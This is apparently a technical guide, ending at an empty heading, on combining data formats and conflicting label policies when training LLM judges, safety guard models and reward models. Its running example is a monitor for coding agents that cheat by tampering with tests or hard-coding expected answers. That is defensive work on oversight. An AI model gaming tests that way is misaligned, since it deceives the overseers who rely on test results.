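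$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \big(wH_{\text{point}} + (1-w)H_{\text{pair}}\big)^{-1}\big(wH_{\text{point}}\theta^*_{\text{point}} + (1-w)H_{\text{pair}}\theta^*_{\text{pair}}\big)$$

This is an average of the two optima, with each format weighted by both its curvature and its share of the data.

In one dimension it becomes simple arithmetic. Put the pointwise optimum at 0 and the pairwise optimum at 1, with equal shares of data and a pointwise curvature of 1. If the pairwise curvature is 4, the joint optimum is

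$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4} = 0.8$$

Although half of its training data was pointwise, the model ends up most of the way towards the setting that suits comparisons. Its extra pointwise loss is half the squared distance between its setting and 0, the best setting for pointwise scoring.

| Pairwise curvature | Joint optimum | Extra pointwise loss |
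|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

Merging the two separate models equally gives 0.5 in every row, with an extra loss of 0.125. Joint training does worse than merging in the first row, the same in the second and much better in the third. The second row is an example of a general rule that joint training gives the same model as merging with a weight of $w$ when the two losses curve identically in every direction. In a real model the curvatures differ between directions, and joint training can stay near the pointwise optimum wherever the pairwise loss is flat, while merging moves the parameters by the same fraction in every direction.

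Zangooei and colleagues derive two conditions for pairwise data to be useful to a judge that will only ever score single responses:

$$\nabla L_{\text{pair}}(\theta^*_{\text{point}}) \approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^{\top}H_{\text{pair}}\,u \gg 0$$

The first condition requires the pairwise loss to be nearly flat at the pointwise optimum, so that adding it doesn't move the model away from that optimum. The example badly violates this condition when the pairwise curvature is 4, because the slope at 0 is then −4. The second condition requires the pairwise loss to be steep along the directions $u$ that determine whether a response meets the criterion.

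A steeply curved pairwise loss is useful because the pointwise labels are limited. Suppose the true optimum is 0 for both formats, but quirks in a small pointwise sample move its apparent optimum to 0.3. Training on the pointwise data alone ends at 0.3. Adding pairwise data with a curvature of 4 lowers the joint optimum to 0.06. Flat pairwise data, with a curvature of 0.1, does no harm but only lowers it to 0.27.

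Merging can help in this account too, by cancelling errors that the two models don't share. The best weight on the pointwise model is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{1+2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{v(1-\rho)}{b}$$

where $v$ is the size of the random error in each model, $\rho$ the correlation between the two models' errors, and $b$ the squared distance between the two optima, measured by how much it costs in pointwise loss. If $\kappa$ is 1, the best weight is two thirds. If the optima are far apart or the models make the same errors, $\kappa$ is close to 0 and the best merge is almost entirely the pointwise model.

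### Pairs that differ only in the label

Zangooei and colleagues designed a method, counterfactual pairwise augmentation, to meet both conditions. For each labelled response, one language model writes a response intended to get the opposite label for the same query. A second model audits the pair by comparing the two responses in both orders, and the method keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. The judge then trains on both the original pointwise examples and the new pairs.

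Each comparison pair should contain one response that meets the criterion and one that doesn't, so a judge that labels single responses correctly should already compare them correctly. The two responses should also be alike in style, length and topic, so that only the criterion can explain which is better.

The experiment trained separate LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B for six yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion had 792 to 1,400 pointwise training examples and slightly fewer pairwise ones. All tests were pointwise. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, using the best of three merge weights for each criterion.

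| Criterion | Pointwise only | Merged | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-written | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Criminal content | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Harmful content | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Hallucination | 94.9 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool parameters | 88.8 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correctness | 94.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Joint training scored highest on every criterion, though its lead over pointwise-only training on harmful content was within the variation between test runs. Merging lowered the score on four of the six criteria. Training on the pairs alone brought the average to 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5, even though every pair contained one response that met the criterion and one that didn't. Learning to choose between such responses evidently taught the model little about the threshold for meeting a criterion.

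The merged models scored 81.3 on average with a weight of 0.25 on the pointwise model, 83.4 with 0.5 and 86.6 with 0.75. The formula predicts this pattern when $\kappa$ is small. But it also predicts that some weight below 1 beats pointwise-only training unless the two models' errors are identical, and a weight such as 0.9 might have beaten it.

The proposed explanation is a conjecture, as Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge. The results support it, but the experiment did not measure the slope or curvature of either loss. The pairs may also be less well matched than the argument requires. In the paper's worked example, the query is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives a few brief tips, and the counterfactual is a longer refusal that offers personal safety advice instead. The two responses differ in length, tone and content as well as harmfulness.

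A simpler explanation is that the joint judge saw more responses. Its training set was about twice as large, and the pairs contained new responses with labels that a strong model had checked. The experiment has no run that adds those responses as ordinary pointwise examples instead. It also used only one seed per model. On the correctness criterion, the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different answers. A counterfactual written for a training question may therefore resemble an answer in the test set, which would favour the joint judge.

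### Reconciling the two results

Joint training did worse than merging in Prometheus 2 but better in the later experiment. Zangooei and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They describe the Prometheus 2 comparisons as a separately collected set, and say its optimum is unlikely to be near the pointwise one and its errors are largely independent. That description doesn't fit, because Kim and colleagues built their pairs from the same responses and scores as their pointwise data.

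Other differences in how the pairs were made could still account for the reversal. A Prometheus 2 pair can combine responses scored 4 and 5, or 1 and 2, so its label gives no information about any particular boundary. The two responses are separate texts that differ in many ways. The prompts also differ, because the scoring prompt describes what each score from 1 to 5 means and the comparison prompt omits these descriptions. Two thirds of the joint training examples therefore gave the model no practice with the scale that its scores depend on. In the later experiment, the comparison prompt was the scoring prompt with room for a second response.

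So the Prometheus 2 comparisons were plausibly like the first row of the one-dimensional example, with a steep loss that has its optimum elsewhere. Merging is safer in that case because it limits how far the comparisons can move the model. But nobody measured those losses, and the two experiments also differ in base model, number of criteria and scoring scale. The seed-merging test doesn't resolve this either, because models trained on identical data probably share most of their errors, so averaging them would cancel little.

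A builder could also train on comparison first and then on scoring. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, tried this on essay marking with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They used human marks for grammar, vocabulary and syntax to form pairs of essays, trained the model to rank the essays in each pair, and then trained it to predict the marks. They tested eight versions on each trait, and 20 of the 24 average results were below those of a model trained only on the marks.

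Hallaç and Oğul emphasise that the best of the eight other versions beat this baseline in 11 of 15 test runs, but the best was chosen separately for each run. If all nine models were equally good, the baseline would come first in only one run in nine, so the best of the others would beat it in about 13 of the 15. The more useful finding is that one pass over the pairs generally did less harm than training on them for longer. How accurately a model ranked essays also barely correlated with how well it later marked them (0.05). The pairs contained no information beyond the marks themselves, so the ranking stage could add little.

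### Judges that handle several formats

Larger projects have trained single judges on several formats and got good results in all of them. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge on 680,000 examples covering scores, comparisons and yes-or-no classification. Each example contained a good evaluation and a bad one, and training raised the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. The 8-billion-parameter version improved on its base model in every format, with comparison accuracy rising from 71.3% to 80.9%, classification accuracy from 82.4% to 85.4%, and correlation on scoring from 0.55 to 0.68.

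Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning on single responses, pairs and longer lists to train a judge that can run code to check a response. On a set of reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter version trained without a teacher model reached 70.3% when scoring responses separately and 75.7% when comparing them. The base model reached 61.1% and 65.5%.

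So one model can learn several formats without collapsing in any of them. But neither project trained the same model on one format alone, so their results can't show whether the other formats helped or hurt. In Prometheus 2, joint training also improved scoring over the base models, but by less than training on scores alone.

J1 uses comparisons to train a judge that scores one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair, had the judge score each response from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt, and rewarded it when the better response got the higher score. They trained this pointwise judge and a pairwise judge on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs.

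With 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge was about as accurate as the pairwise judge on a reasoning benchmark. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%, so its accuracy is 58.5% with half credit for ties. The pairwise judge was right 59.2% of the time in one order and 58.4% in the other. It was right in both orders for only 39.1% of the pairs, but comparing that figure with the pointwise judge's 53.8% exaggerates the difference, because the pairwise judge had to be right twice. The advantage of scoring responses separately was that their order could not change the verdict.

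J1's pointwise judge is still not a monitor, because its reward, like a reward model's loss, doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. A team that trained a judge this way would need labelled transcripts to find out which scores indicate cheating.

### Fine-tuned judges in an unfamiliar format

The training format also matters when a builder uses a finished judge for a different task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested four published judges on each other's test sets. Prometheus-13B, a predecessor of Prometheus 2 trained only to score single responses, reached a correlation of 0.864 on its own test, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. On three sets of comparisons, its accuracy was 24.6%, 29.0% and 16.2%, compared with 84.2%, 75.8% and 56.9% for GPT-4.

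Much of that failure came from the format. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus score the two responses separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy on the three sets of comparisons rose to 54.2%, 45.3% and 47.8%. Conversely, JudgeLM-7B, which was trained on pairs, did poorly at scoring, with a correlation of only 0.398 on the Prometheus scoring test. Auto-J, the only one of the four judges trained in both formats, reached 0.614 on that test and did reasonably well on all three sets of comparisons, though it also differs from the others in size and data.

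Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned these judges into classifiers for one task. They trained a much smaller classification model on the same data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model. The two models made similar predictions, which were closer to each other than to GPT-4's. Some of the published judges had also stopped following instructions. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before answering, both still produced their usual output. A builder therefore can't count on changing a fine-tuned monitor's label policy by editing its prompt.

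Even scoring and classification aren't fully interchangeable, although both involve reading a single response. In the SFR-Judge comparison, Wang and colleagues asked judges trained to give scores to answer yes or no instead. Prometheus 2's 7-billion-parameter model got 43.6% right on average, and the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge got 85.4%. If the team's monitor will return a flag, its training examples should also end in a flag.

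### What to do with a set of comparisons

The team should not simply mix the 350,000 code preferences with its transcripts. The preferences concern qualities such as speed and readability, so they are unlikely to depend much on whether a program cheats, and some of them will favour a fast cheat over a slow honest program. If a borrowed dataset has scores or labels for the individual items behind its pairs, those are usually a better starting point, because converting them into pairs discards how good each item is on its own.

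Pairs made from the team's own transcripts are more promising. Rewriting a transcript is harder than rewriting a chat response, because changing one command also changes the test results and everything the agent does next. A careless edit could leave an inconsistency that reveals the label. The team could instead run the agent several times on each programming problem and pair an honest run with a cheating one. The two runs will differ in more ways than a transcript and its minimally edited copy, but both are real transcripts.

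To learn whether the comparison format helps, the team needs to train three models. The first trains on the original transcripts, the second on those plus the new transcripts as separate labelled examples, and the third on the original transcripts plus the pairs. If the third is no better than the second, any benefit came from having more transcripts, and the team can keep the simpler format.

If the only comparisons available come from elsewhere, merging may not help, but it takes less compute to try than joint training. The team trains a comparison model separately, then merges it with the pointwise monitor, giving the monitor weights such as 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. It can try all of these without retraining either model, and it picks the one that does best on the validation set. It should also try a weight of 1, which leaves the pointwise monitor unchanged, so that it can reject the comparisons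 altogether.

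## Combining safety datasets whose labels follow different policies

Two datasets can share a format and still label the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose another group offers the team 3,000 transcripts from coding agents, labelled as cheating or honest like the team's own. The team labels every attempt at cheating as cheating, but the other group labels only successful ones that way.

### A conflict over one case in ten

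The team trains on 1,000 of its own transcripts and all 3,000 of the other group's. In each set, a tenth of the transcripts are failed attempts, in which the agent tampers with a test and gains nothing. The two groups disagree only on how to label these attempts.

| Type of transcript | Team's labels | Other group's labels | Share labelled cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating | Cheating | Cheating | 100% |
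| Failed attempt | Cheating (100 transcripts) | Honest (300 transcripts) | 25% |
| No cheating | Honest | Honest | 0% |

A model trained to predict these labels does best by giving every failed attempt a score of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies them all as honest. This matches 300 of the 400 training labels but is wrong for every failed attempt the monitor will be used on. If a monitor trained only on the target data could learn the team's policy perfectly, adding the other data would cut accuracy from 100% to 90%.

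More data from both groups in the same proportions would leave the share at 25%, and a larger model would only estimate that share more precisely, because nothing in a transcript shows whose policy applies. A model that could recognise the source might learn both policies, but it might also start relying on the source for other judgements.

Failed attempts would score above 0.5 if the team took fewer than 1,000 of the other group's transcripts, or weighted its own more than three times as heavily. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would also work, but only because the team's policy is stricter than the other group's wherever the two differ.

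Policies can also differ in both directions. Suppose only half of the disputed tenth are failed attempts. The other half are honest, partly correct programs that happen to pass the visible tests, which the other group flags and the team doesn't. The failed attempts still score 0.25, but the partly correct programs score 0.75, so any threshold low enough to flag the failed attempts also flags the partly correct programs. A threshold of 0.5 gets the whole tenth wrong. The team does best by flagging both kinds or neither, which loses 5 points.

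### Qwen3Guard's third label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models built by Alibaba's Qwen team, notes that differing policies across safety datasets make both training and evaluation less reliable. To address this, the team added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application.

Few examples had the "controversial" label, so the team created more from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the second half, and any item they disagreed on became "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to correct remaining errors.

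A user can run the finished guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on English prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
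| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

Neither mode suits all five benchmarks. Strict mode produces too many false alarms by the standards of ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and loose mode misses too many unsafe prompts by the standards of Aegis. The two modes differ only on controversial prompts, so the scores imply that annotators considered fewer than 35% of those prompts unsafe on ToxicChat and more than 45% on Aegis. Some of that gap may come from differences between the benchmarks' prompts.

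The published average of 90.0 covers these five benchmarks and two easier ones, and uses the better mode for each benchmark. Someone deploying the guard has to pick a mode without knowing which one would better match a benchmark's labels. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode alone 86.3, both slightly below the 87.0 of the best older guard in the comparison, which has only one setting.

The third label also covers only conflicts over prompts near a single boundary between safe and unsafe, where two models that lean in opposite directions will disagree. The two models may well agree on a case that the user's policy labels differently from most of the training data.

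*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) tested the effect of policy strictness on a fixed set of items. Human annotators graded prompts and responses from public datasets on five levels of severity, and the researchers then moved the line between safe and unsafe. The strict policy counts only benign items as safe, while the loose one also includes the two mildest levels of harm. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each policy.

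Part of this drop occurs because half the items are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loose one, and F1 falls when unsafe items become rarer, even if error rates stay the same. A guard with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate would score 90 under the strict policy and 82 under the loose one. The rest of the drop suggests that Qwen3Guard's scores don't follow severity closely enough for a new threshold to compensate.

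### Mapping categories onto one scheme

The easiest fix is to match up the categories of different datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* did this to build a benchmark called GuardZoo. For example, it merged WildGuardMix's category for violence and physical harm with BeaverTails' category for violence and aiding and abetting. This matching left 19 categories, and the paper then combined those that often occur together to get the final 15.

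Mapping takes little more than reading each dataset's guidelines, but it leaves the individual labels unchanged. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a category such as privacy violation can mean very different things on social media and in human resources. In the example, if the other group's positive label is "reward hacking" and the team's is "cheating", mapping one to the other makes the datasets look compatible, but the failed attempts still have opposite labels. GuardZoo relabelled everything, on the grounds that mapping alone would leave too many mismatches.

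### Relabelling everything under one policy

Three language models from different companies labelled each of GuardZoo's 32,460 items. If all three agreed on whether an item was safe and which categories it violated, their label became final. They disagreed on 12,327 items (38%), which human annotators then labelled using written definitions and examples.

Human labelling takes considerable time. Ding and colleagues' annotators labelled about 90 items an hour with suggestions from a language model, and 25 an hour from scratch. At those rates, one pass over GuardZoo's disputed items would take about 140 hours with suggestions or 490 without. The team would be slower on coding transcripts, which are longer than most chat messages. They would also need to check the suggestions carefully, because Ding and colleagues' annotators agreed with only 69.9% of them for prompts and 63.2% for responses,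 though those annotators were grading severity, which is harder than choosing between safe and unsafe.

Labeling all the sources under one policy doesn't make them interchangeable. After training on seven of GuardZoo's sources, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 91.3 on unsafe content in held-out items from those sources, but only 36.9 on the two sources left out of training. A Llama Guard model of the same size fell from 90.5 to 66.1. Because the policy was the same throughout, the drops must come from differences in the content or in the share of unsafe items. The experiments all use the new labels, so they can't show how much better these are for training than the original labels.

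Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) relied more heavily on a single model in *Protect*. They collected public and private datasets for a commercial guard, mapped the labels to "passed" or "failed" in four categories, and found that many annotations seemed to follow keywords rather than context. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose new labels and audited samples of them. The relabeling changed 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts, 9,738 from failed to passed and only 341 from passed to failed.

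Careless annotation would usually produce errors in both directions, so a ratio of nearly 29 to 1 looks more like a looser policy replacing a strict one. A guard trained on the original labels would have learned to flag many texts that the new policy allows.

The 48,218 relabelled texts include both the training and test sets, so the reported results measure agreement with the new policy. On sexism, for example, Protect's accuracy is 95.0%, against 92.1% for the older guard WildGuard. But Protect, unlike WildGuard, was trained on labels produced by the same process as the test labels, so some of its lead may come from having learned Gemini's judgement of borderline cases. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had helped to produce the labels. A team that relabels auxiliary data with a language model should keep its own human labels on the test transcripts.

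### Dropping the disputed items

Discarding contested items avoids the need for people to resolve them. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had three models assign each unsafe item to one of 28 subcategories and kept the items on which at least two agreed, about 93% of the total. In a human check of 300 items, people agreed with more than 90% of the majority labels. The vote settled only the type of harm. Items kept the safe or unsafe labels of their original datasets, so any conflict between those datasets over what counts as unsafe would remain.

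Filtering can remove good labels as well as bad ones, as *SafeLens* (2026) acknowledges about its method for cleaning a video dataset. It also removes borderline cases first, and those are the ones a model most needs to learn from. Dropping every GuardZoo item on which the three models disagreed would have removed 38% of the data, including nearly all the difficult items.

In the example, dropping failed attempts from both sets would leave the monitor with no training examples for a tenth of its future cases. The team should drop only the other group's 300 and keep its own 100, which then determine how the monitor scores failed attempts. The team must also keep failed attempts in the test set, or the monitor's results will improve only because the hard cases are gone.

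### Putting the policy in the prompt

The remaining fix keeps every label and adds the policy to the input. Prompts for the team's transcripts would include the rule "count every attempt", and prompts for the other group's transcripts would include "count only successful cheating". The labels would no longer conflict, because the correct answer would depend on both the rule and the transcript. The 300 failed attempts labelled honest would become useful, because the model could learn from them how the answer changes with the rule.

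Guard models trained on a fixed set of categories perform poorly on new rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested how well several of them could judge whether web agents had complied with stated policies. Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 42% and an F1 of 0.60, about what a model would get by flagging everything. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of almost zero, so it flagged almost nothing.

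Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained guards that read the policy first. They rewrote four public safety datasets in this form, turning a "harmful" label into a violation of a broad rule such as "Do not print harmful content" or a narrower one based on the dataset's own definitions. They combined these with DynaBench, a new dataset with 40,000 different policies, many of them business rules on topics such as refunds and discounts. The table gives F1 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Each training run ended with reinforcement learning on a further 11,000 examples from the same sources.

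| Fine-tuning data | WildGuard test | DynaBench test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Mixing still lowered scores on both tests. The model trained on 40,000 examples of each scored 5.1 points lower on WildGuard than the model trained on safety data alone, and 3.6 points lower on DynaBench than the model trained on DynaBench alone. Some of this may come from the reinforcement learning stage, which stayed the same size and so included fewer examples from each source. Some may also be chance, since doubling the same mixture lowered the WildGuard score by 2.7 points. The mixed model still had the highest average across the two tests, which is what a builder wants from a general guard. The team has one target task, so it would care more about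 the lower score on that task.

The wording of the policy text may also matter. If two datasets follow different definitions of harmful content and a builder describes both with "Do not print harmful content", their labels still conflict, so the text has to state how the definitions differ. If every example from a dataset comes with the same policy text, the model can treat that text as a tag for the dataset and never learn to apply the rule.

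Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether guards apply the rules they are given. They took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rule, which made "safe" the correct answer. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with no guard training, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-4B flags few violations to begin with, which may explain part of its higher rate. But changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

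Li and colleagues therefore gave every training example a different list of rules. Their 4-billion-parameter guard reached 72.2% accuracy on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, hardly better than the larger DynaGuard model's 71.8%. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to change a permission, condition or exception in the policy while keeping the recorded interaction fixed, and to update the label to match. The team could do the same by including each failed attempt twice, once under each rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses this idea to test image guards, checking whether the verdict on an image changes when the policy does.

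Training a guard model on one set of policies may not help it apply others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policy examples from one benchmark's training set raised a small guard model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but raised its scores on two other benchmarks only slightly.

Long policies with exceptions remain difficult even for large models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation violated. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules, the next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated everything in invented terms. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model listed exactly the right rules.

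| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| FlexGuard, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

This measure is strict because the average conversation violates about six rules and a single error counts as failure. A monitor that only has to report whether any rule was broken would do better. The large gain for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, came from judging one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions already attached. At the middle level this takes about 29 judgements per conversation instead of one. A cheating policy with four or five rules would need far fewer, so checking each rule separately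 would be practical for the team.

### Auditing the labels before merging

To choose between these repairs, the team can relabel a sample of the other group's transcripts. It first writes down its policy, with examples of borderline cases. It then draws transcripts from each category, hides the original labels, and has two annotators label them independently under that policy. The sample should also include some of the team's own transcripts, to measure how often the new labels match the team's original ones.

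*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guards respect authorisation. Three annotators used shared guidelines to label 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91. Discussion of the other 14 cases changed three majority labels. The annotators also wrote notes on how they interpreted 67 cases, and a builder could use notes like these to improve the policy text.

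The team should count two kinds of disagreement separately. If its own annotators disagree with each other, its policy is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the source's label, the source has either made mistakes or followed another policy. An audit of 100 transcripts in each of four categories might turn out like this:

| Category | Annotators disagree | Annotators agree, source label differs | Decision |
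|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| Failed attempt | 6 | 91 | Relabel as cheating |
| Partly correct program | 28 | 9 | Clarify the policy, then repeat |
| Plainly honest run | 1 | 1 | Keep |

The overall rate of disagreement would hide this pattern, especially in a random sample, where failed attempts are only a tenth of the transcripts. A disagreement rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points with 100 transcripts in a category and 6 points with 25, so a small sample will reveal only large conflicts. At 25 transcripts an hour, two annotators would need 16 hours each.

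How the team should fix the labels depends on whether the disagreements mostly go one way. Scattered errors in both directions are ordinary noise, and the team can usually tolerate a few per cent. If nearly all the disagreements in a category go one way, as with the failed attempts, the team can reverse the source's labels for that category without reading every transcript, provided it has a reliable rule for identifying the category. For the failed attempts, it could look for runs that changed a test file but didn't pass. Without such a rule, the team has to relabel the category by hand or drop it from the borrowed data. Putting the policy in the prompt is worth the extra difficulty mainly when the monitor has to serve several policies or the team expects its own to change.

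## Combining preference and step labels to train a reward model

The team might also want a reward model to improve its coding agent. Most public data for training reward models consists of preferences between two responses. Sources of preferences can conflict, just as safety datasets can, but a reward model that only ranks attempts has no threshold for the team to adjust afterwards.

### A 70–30 split under the Bradley–Terry loss

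Suppose the team pools preferences from two groups of annotators, and some of the pairs set a slow honest program against a fast one that hard-codes the expected answers. One group always prefers the honest program and supplies 70% of the labels on these pairs. The other group always prefers the fast program and supplies 30%. If $d$ is the honest program's score minus the fast program's, the average Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs is

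$$L(d) = -0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$:

$$d = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

A margin of 0.85 follows neither group's rule. The first group's labels alone would keep raising the margin, while the second group's alone would keep lowering it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in score, and here the regression's predicted probabilities match the share of labels on each side.

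The honest program still ranks first, so a test on the first group's pairs would show perfect accuracy. The harm appears when the programs also differ in another way, such as readability. Suppose 95% of both groups' labels favour the more readable of two programs, which gives a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If the model adds up its margins, a readable cheat beats an unreadable honest program by 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.09, so a system that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will choose the cheat.

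If most of the labels come from outside the team, even the ranking reverses. With 2,000 of the team's own pairs and 6,000 outside pairs that follow the opposite rule, the margin is log(2,000/6,000), or about −1.10. The team would have to give each of its own pairs a weight of 57 to make honesty count as much as readability.

A 70–30 split could also come from a single group of annotators who were all unsure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences. If the team knows which group supplied each label, it can avoid this problem by comparing the groups' labels on similar pairs.

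Some methods keep disagreement between annotators instead of averaging it. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. When two groups of annotators label the same kind of prompt, someone still has to decide which model's preferences to follow. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several annotations per pair to train models that predict a spread as well as an average score, and compares them with models trained on majority votes. A majority vote would turn a 70–30 split into a unanimous label, which helps only if the larger group follows the rule the team wants.

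### What 39 preference datasets teach

Reward models learn noticeably different preferences from different public datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained one reward model on each of 39 datasets and another on all of them combined, then tested every model on seven benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Training data | Human preference | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Average of seven |
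|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-100k | 69.4 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 61.7 |
| OLMo 2 mixture | 63.1 | 71.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 41.9 | 56.3 | 51.3 | 44.8 |
| All 39 combined | 65.5 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 68.9 |

Arena-100k contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a chatbot comparison website. It produced the best of the 39 models on human preference but the sixth worst on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model judges substance when responses differ in style. The OLMo 2 mixture, built for training an open language model, did the reverse. Perhaps Arena users vote partly for style. An earlier set of 55,000 Arena votes gave a similar result, with 67.1 on human preference and 55.6 on RM-Bench. The model trained on harmlessness preferences scored below 50% on human preference, so its rankings contradicted people's choices more often than not.

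The model trained on the best single dataset scored half a point higher on average than the model trained on all 39 combined. Liu and colleagues conclude that simply accumulating pairs doesn't improve a reward model, but the gap is too small to show that combining the datasets did harm. In another of their experiments, models trained on three similar subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, and the lead of the best of 39 models is probably partly luck. The combined model tied for third place overall, a good result for a builder who doesn't know which dataset to pick. The evidence of harm is stronger on RewardBench, a test of chat, safety and reasoning, where 25 of the 39 single datasets beat the combination, some by about 8 points.

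These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the datasets differ greatly in size and some of the larger ones contain smaller ones. The closest to a controlled comparison is between two versions of one dataset, with and without safety pairs. The model trained with safety pairs scored 5.7 points higher on RewardBench and 9.1 higher on RM-Bench, but 2.1 lower on JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions. There was only one training run per version, so the lower JudgeBench score could be due to chance.

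Liu and colleagues got much larger gains by checking labels than by adding pairs. Over eight rounds of adding data without checks, the average score rose from 70.0 to 72.2. When they kept only pairs whose labels passed checks by people and by language models that had seen similar human-labelled examples, the score reached 79.0. Reversing the labels that failed, instead of discarding those pairs, raised it to 83.0. With checks that lacked human guidance, the score reached only 74.2.

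### Adding long-form preferences to a general mixture

A dataset about a different kind of task may cause no conflict. For *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 33,000 preferences between long-form responses. The responses answered questions from web pages, described restaurants from structured data, or summarised news articles. OpenAI's o3 model compared each pair three times on criteria such as hallucination and completeness, and the majority result became the label. In a sample of 300, human majority votes agreed with 81% of the labels.

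The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 general preferences, on the 33,000 new ones, and on both.

| Test | General only | Long-form only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form responses | 74.0 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Chat | 98.4 | – | 98.7 |
| Hard chat | 59.0 | – | 59.2 |
| Safety | 93.7 | – | 94.0 |
| Reasoning | 90.5 | – | 92.4 |

Adding the long-form pairs to the general mixture raised accuracy on long-form responses by 12 points, with no loss in any other category. The 50,000 general pairs, however, changed long-form accuracy by only 0.1 points, far less than the 1,500-pair long-form test can detect. The results support combining the two sets to train a general reward model, but they give little reason to add the general pairs if only long-form responses matter.

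### Learning a weight for each pair

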